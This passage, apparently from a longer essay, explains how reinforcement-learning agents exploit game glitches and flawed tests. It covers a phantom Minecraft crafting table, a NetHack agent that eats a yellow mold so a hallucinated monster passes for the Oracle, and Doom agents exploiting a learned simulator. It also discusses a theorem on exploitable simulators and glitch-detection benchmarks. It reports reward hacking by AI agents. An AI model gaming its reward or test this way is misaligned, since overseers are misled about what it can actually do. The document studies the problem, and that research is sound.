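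The game doesn't count this as crafting, but the researchers' software did, because it checked the inventory. The agent learned to collect rewards for a crafting table that didn't work, so it couldn't go on to make a wooden pickaxe, which requires a real table. This case combines a glitch in the game with an interface fault. The researchers couldn't easily have repaired the glitch, but they could presumably have avoided it by rewarding the game's crafting events.

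Another version of the agent, which had imitated only the opening minutes of human games, didn't get stuck using the glitch. The researchers suspected that it had a stronger habit of making basic tools properly. An agent that regularly reaches the later items also gains less from the glitch, since phantom tools bring one quick reward but block the larger ones.

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, worked as designed in one experiment, and only the test was wrong. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, using a reward built from a language model's judgments of what looks like progress. The agent passed the test 40 percent of the time, which was unprecedented. The researchers found that it stayed on the first level and hunted for a yellow mold. Eating one makes the player's character hallucinate, so every monster keeps changing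 its appearance. A monster next to the agent often ended up looking like the Oracle, and the research software recorded a success.

Hallucination is an intended mechanic in NetHack, but the agent never met the Oracle in the game, so the 40 percent is not a success rate for the task, even for a speedrunner who accepts any exploit the game permits. Earlier algorithms had missed the loophole. Klissarov and colleagues speculated that their method explored more deeply and so reached rarer parts of the game. A better agent may therefore find a loophole in a test that had no known ones.

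### A neural network's imitation of Doom

A learned simulator is a neural network trained to predict what happens next in a game. An agent can train inside it much faster or more cheaply than in the game itself. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one for a small Doom scenario in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An agent passes if it averages more than 750 over 100 attempts.

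*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent trained to dodge fireballs in a learned simulation of Doom. Using 10,000 recorded games of random play, one network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolution strategy then trained a very small agent, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside these predictions. Early agents learned to move in ways that stopped fireballs from forming or made them disappear in the simulation, which doesn't work in the real game.

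Ha and Schmidhuber used noise as their defence. The predicting network assigns probabilities to several possible futures, and the software draws one at random. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely future, and at higher values it picks unlikely ones more often. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in the real game. The figures after the ± signs show how much the scores varied between attempts.

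| Temperature | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

Agents that scored almost perfectly in the imitation of Doom did no better than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10, the agent needed no trick to survive in the imitation. The monsters never fired, whatever it did, because the most likely next moment is always one without a new fireball. At 1.15, fireballs moved unpredictably and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason, so a method that depended on small errors in the imitation stopped working. Sticky actions similarly add randomness to Atari games, but to the player's inputs rather than the world.

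Too much noise left the agent with less to learn, as the row for 1.30 shows. The scores in the imitation can't be used to identify 1.15 as the right setting. Ha and Schmidhuber found it by testing in the real game, so they still needed the game they were trying to replace. Because they chose the best of five results, 1,092 is probably a little too high, but it is so far above 750 that the bias hardly matters.

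The score of 2,086 came from a learned simulation of Doom, and nobody proposed counting it as a score in the real game. The decision is easier than in hide-and-seek because the agent can be tested in Doom itself, just as an emulator result can be checked on a console.

### Can a learned simulator be safe from exploitation?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical answer. It adapts the definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues, replacing the two rewards with two versions of the world. Let $J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{sim}}$ be the expected total reward of a way of playing in the real game and in the imitation. The imitation is exploitable if there are two ways of playing, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

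$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{sim}}(\pi') > J_{\text{sim}}(\pi).$$

In the Doom case, $\pi$ could be dodging fireballs and $\pi'$ the movement that puts them out.

The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large enough range of behaviour. If the agent may use any strategy, including ones that change over time, an imitation avoids the problem only if it ranks all strategies exactly as the real game does or gives them all the same score. An imitation that scores every strategy the same teaches the agent nothing, which is nearly what happened at the lowest temperature. Limiting the agent to a short list of strategies doesn't guarantee safety, but it does allow some useful proxy rewards that can't be hacked.

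The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, since it proves that a reversed pair exists but not that training will find it or that the difference will be large. The paper also shows that reversals can be kept below a chosen size if the agent doesn't look too far ahead, because the imitation's errors then have less time to build up. Its introduction mentions speedrunning as an example of the same problem, in which players exploit a game's rough approximation of a world.

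A practical approach is to keep correcting the simulator. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), researchers trained an agent for a ten-hero battle game inside a learned simulator, but judged it only in the real game. They repeatedly retrained the simulator on the agent's newest real games. This corrects the errors that matter most, because an agent that finds an advantage that exists only in the simulator soon tries it in the real game, and the simulator is then retrained on those failed attempts. They also kept the agent's behaviour close to that of the best version so far, and replaced that version only when a new one won in fresh real games.

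The same researchers built a tool that runs identical actions in the real game and the imitation and compares the results for every unit. This resembles console verification, except that the researchers can correct the imitation as soon as they find a difference.

Some errors are visible without any comparison. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) includes a learned simulator for Detective, a text adventure. When the agent tries to dance in a closet, the simulator replies that it can't dance there but awards it ten points anyway. The agent concludes that dancing in the closet worked, which affects what it does next. The paper presents this as an illustration and doesn't estimate how often it happens. A reader can spot the contradiction, but software that reads only the score would miss it.

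### When the bug is the wanted result

Game studios can use the same thorough searching to find bugs. A tester can train an agent to explore a level, instead of winning it, by rewarding it for entering places it has rarely visited, and record every position it reaches. If the agent gets outside the area meant for players, the level has a hole. If it keeps trying to move but its position hardly changes, it may be stuck.

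If an agent reaches a forbidden place, that proves the place can be reached, at least in that version of the game. The hide-and-seek agents provided useful evidence of this kind when they pushed ramps through the walls. A place that never appears in the record is weaker evidence, because something may be blocking the way or the agent may not be good enough to get there.

The agent can't determine whether its discovery is a bug. A character who can't move may have fallen into an unintended gap between two rocks or into a trap that the designers built. Somebody who knows the design has to look at the recording and decide. This is much easier for a game in development than for an Atari cartridge, because the tester can ask the developers who made the level. The developers also decide whether to fix a bug, and may leave a harmless shortcut in the game because players enjoy it.

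### Recognising glitches in footage

An AI model that could recognise glitches in recordings would save testers much of this work, and would help researchers who have thousands of episodes and too little time to watch them. *GlitchBench* (2023) tests models on game scenes in which something has gone wrong, and notes that recognising a glitch takes common-sense knowledge of how physics works in the game's own universe. Ricksand's test for glitchless speedruns, which depends on what is true in the game's world, requires much the same knowledge.

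The task was hard for the best models of 2023. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the larger tests that followed. VideoGameQA-Bench (2025) has nine tasks, including detecting a glitch, identifying when it occurs and writing a bug report. VideoGlitchBench contains 5,238 videos from 120 games, with a description and the time of each glitch.

The survey also gives results from a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues, who tested a model with a single prompt on 100 videos totaling 41 hours. The model's average precision was 0.50, so in a typical video about half of its reports were false alarms. Its accuracy was 0.72, which is hard to judge without knowing how common the glitches were. If only one frame in ten showed a glitch, a program that never reported a glitch would be 90 percent accurate.

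The 41 hours yielded 19,738 frames, or about one every seven and a half seconds. A model given only those frames will miss many brief glitches, but it might still detect a long one, such as the blinking platforms in Q\*bert.

*RefGlitch-Bench* (2026) studies another approach, reference-based detection, in which the model sees a normal picture beside the suspicious one. The survey describes a version that takes the normal picture from earlier in the same video. Comparing the pictures helps when a texture disappears or a character sinks into the floor. It would help less with an agent's strange score, because the phantom crafting table in Minecraft looks like any other item in the inventory, and NetHack's hallucinations look like a fault but are part of the game.
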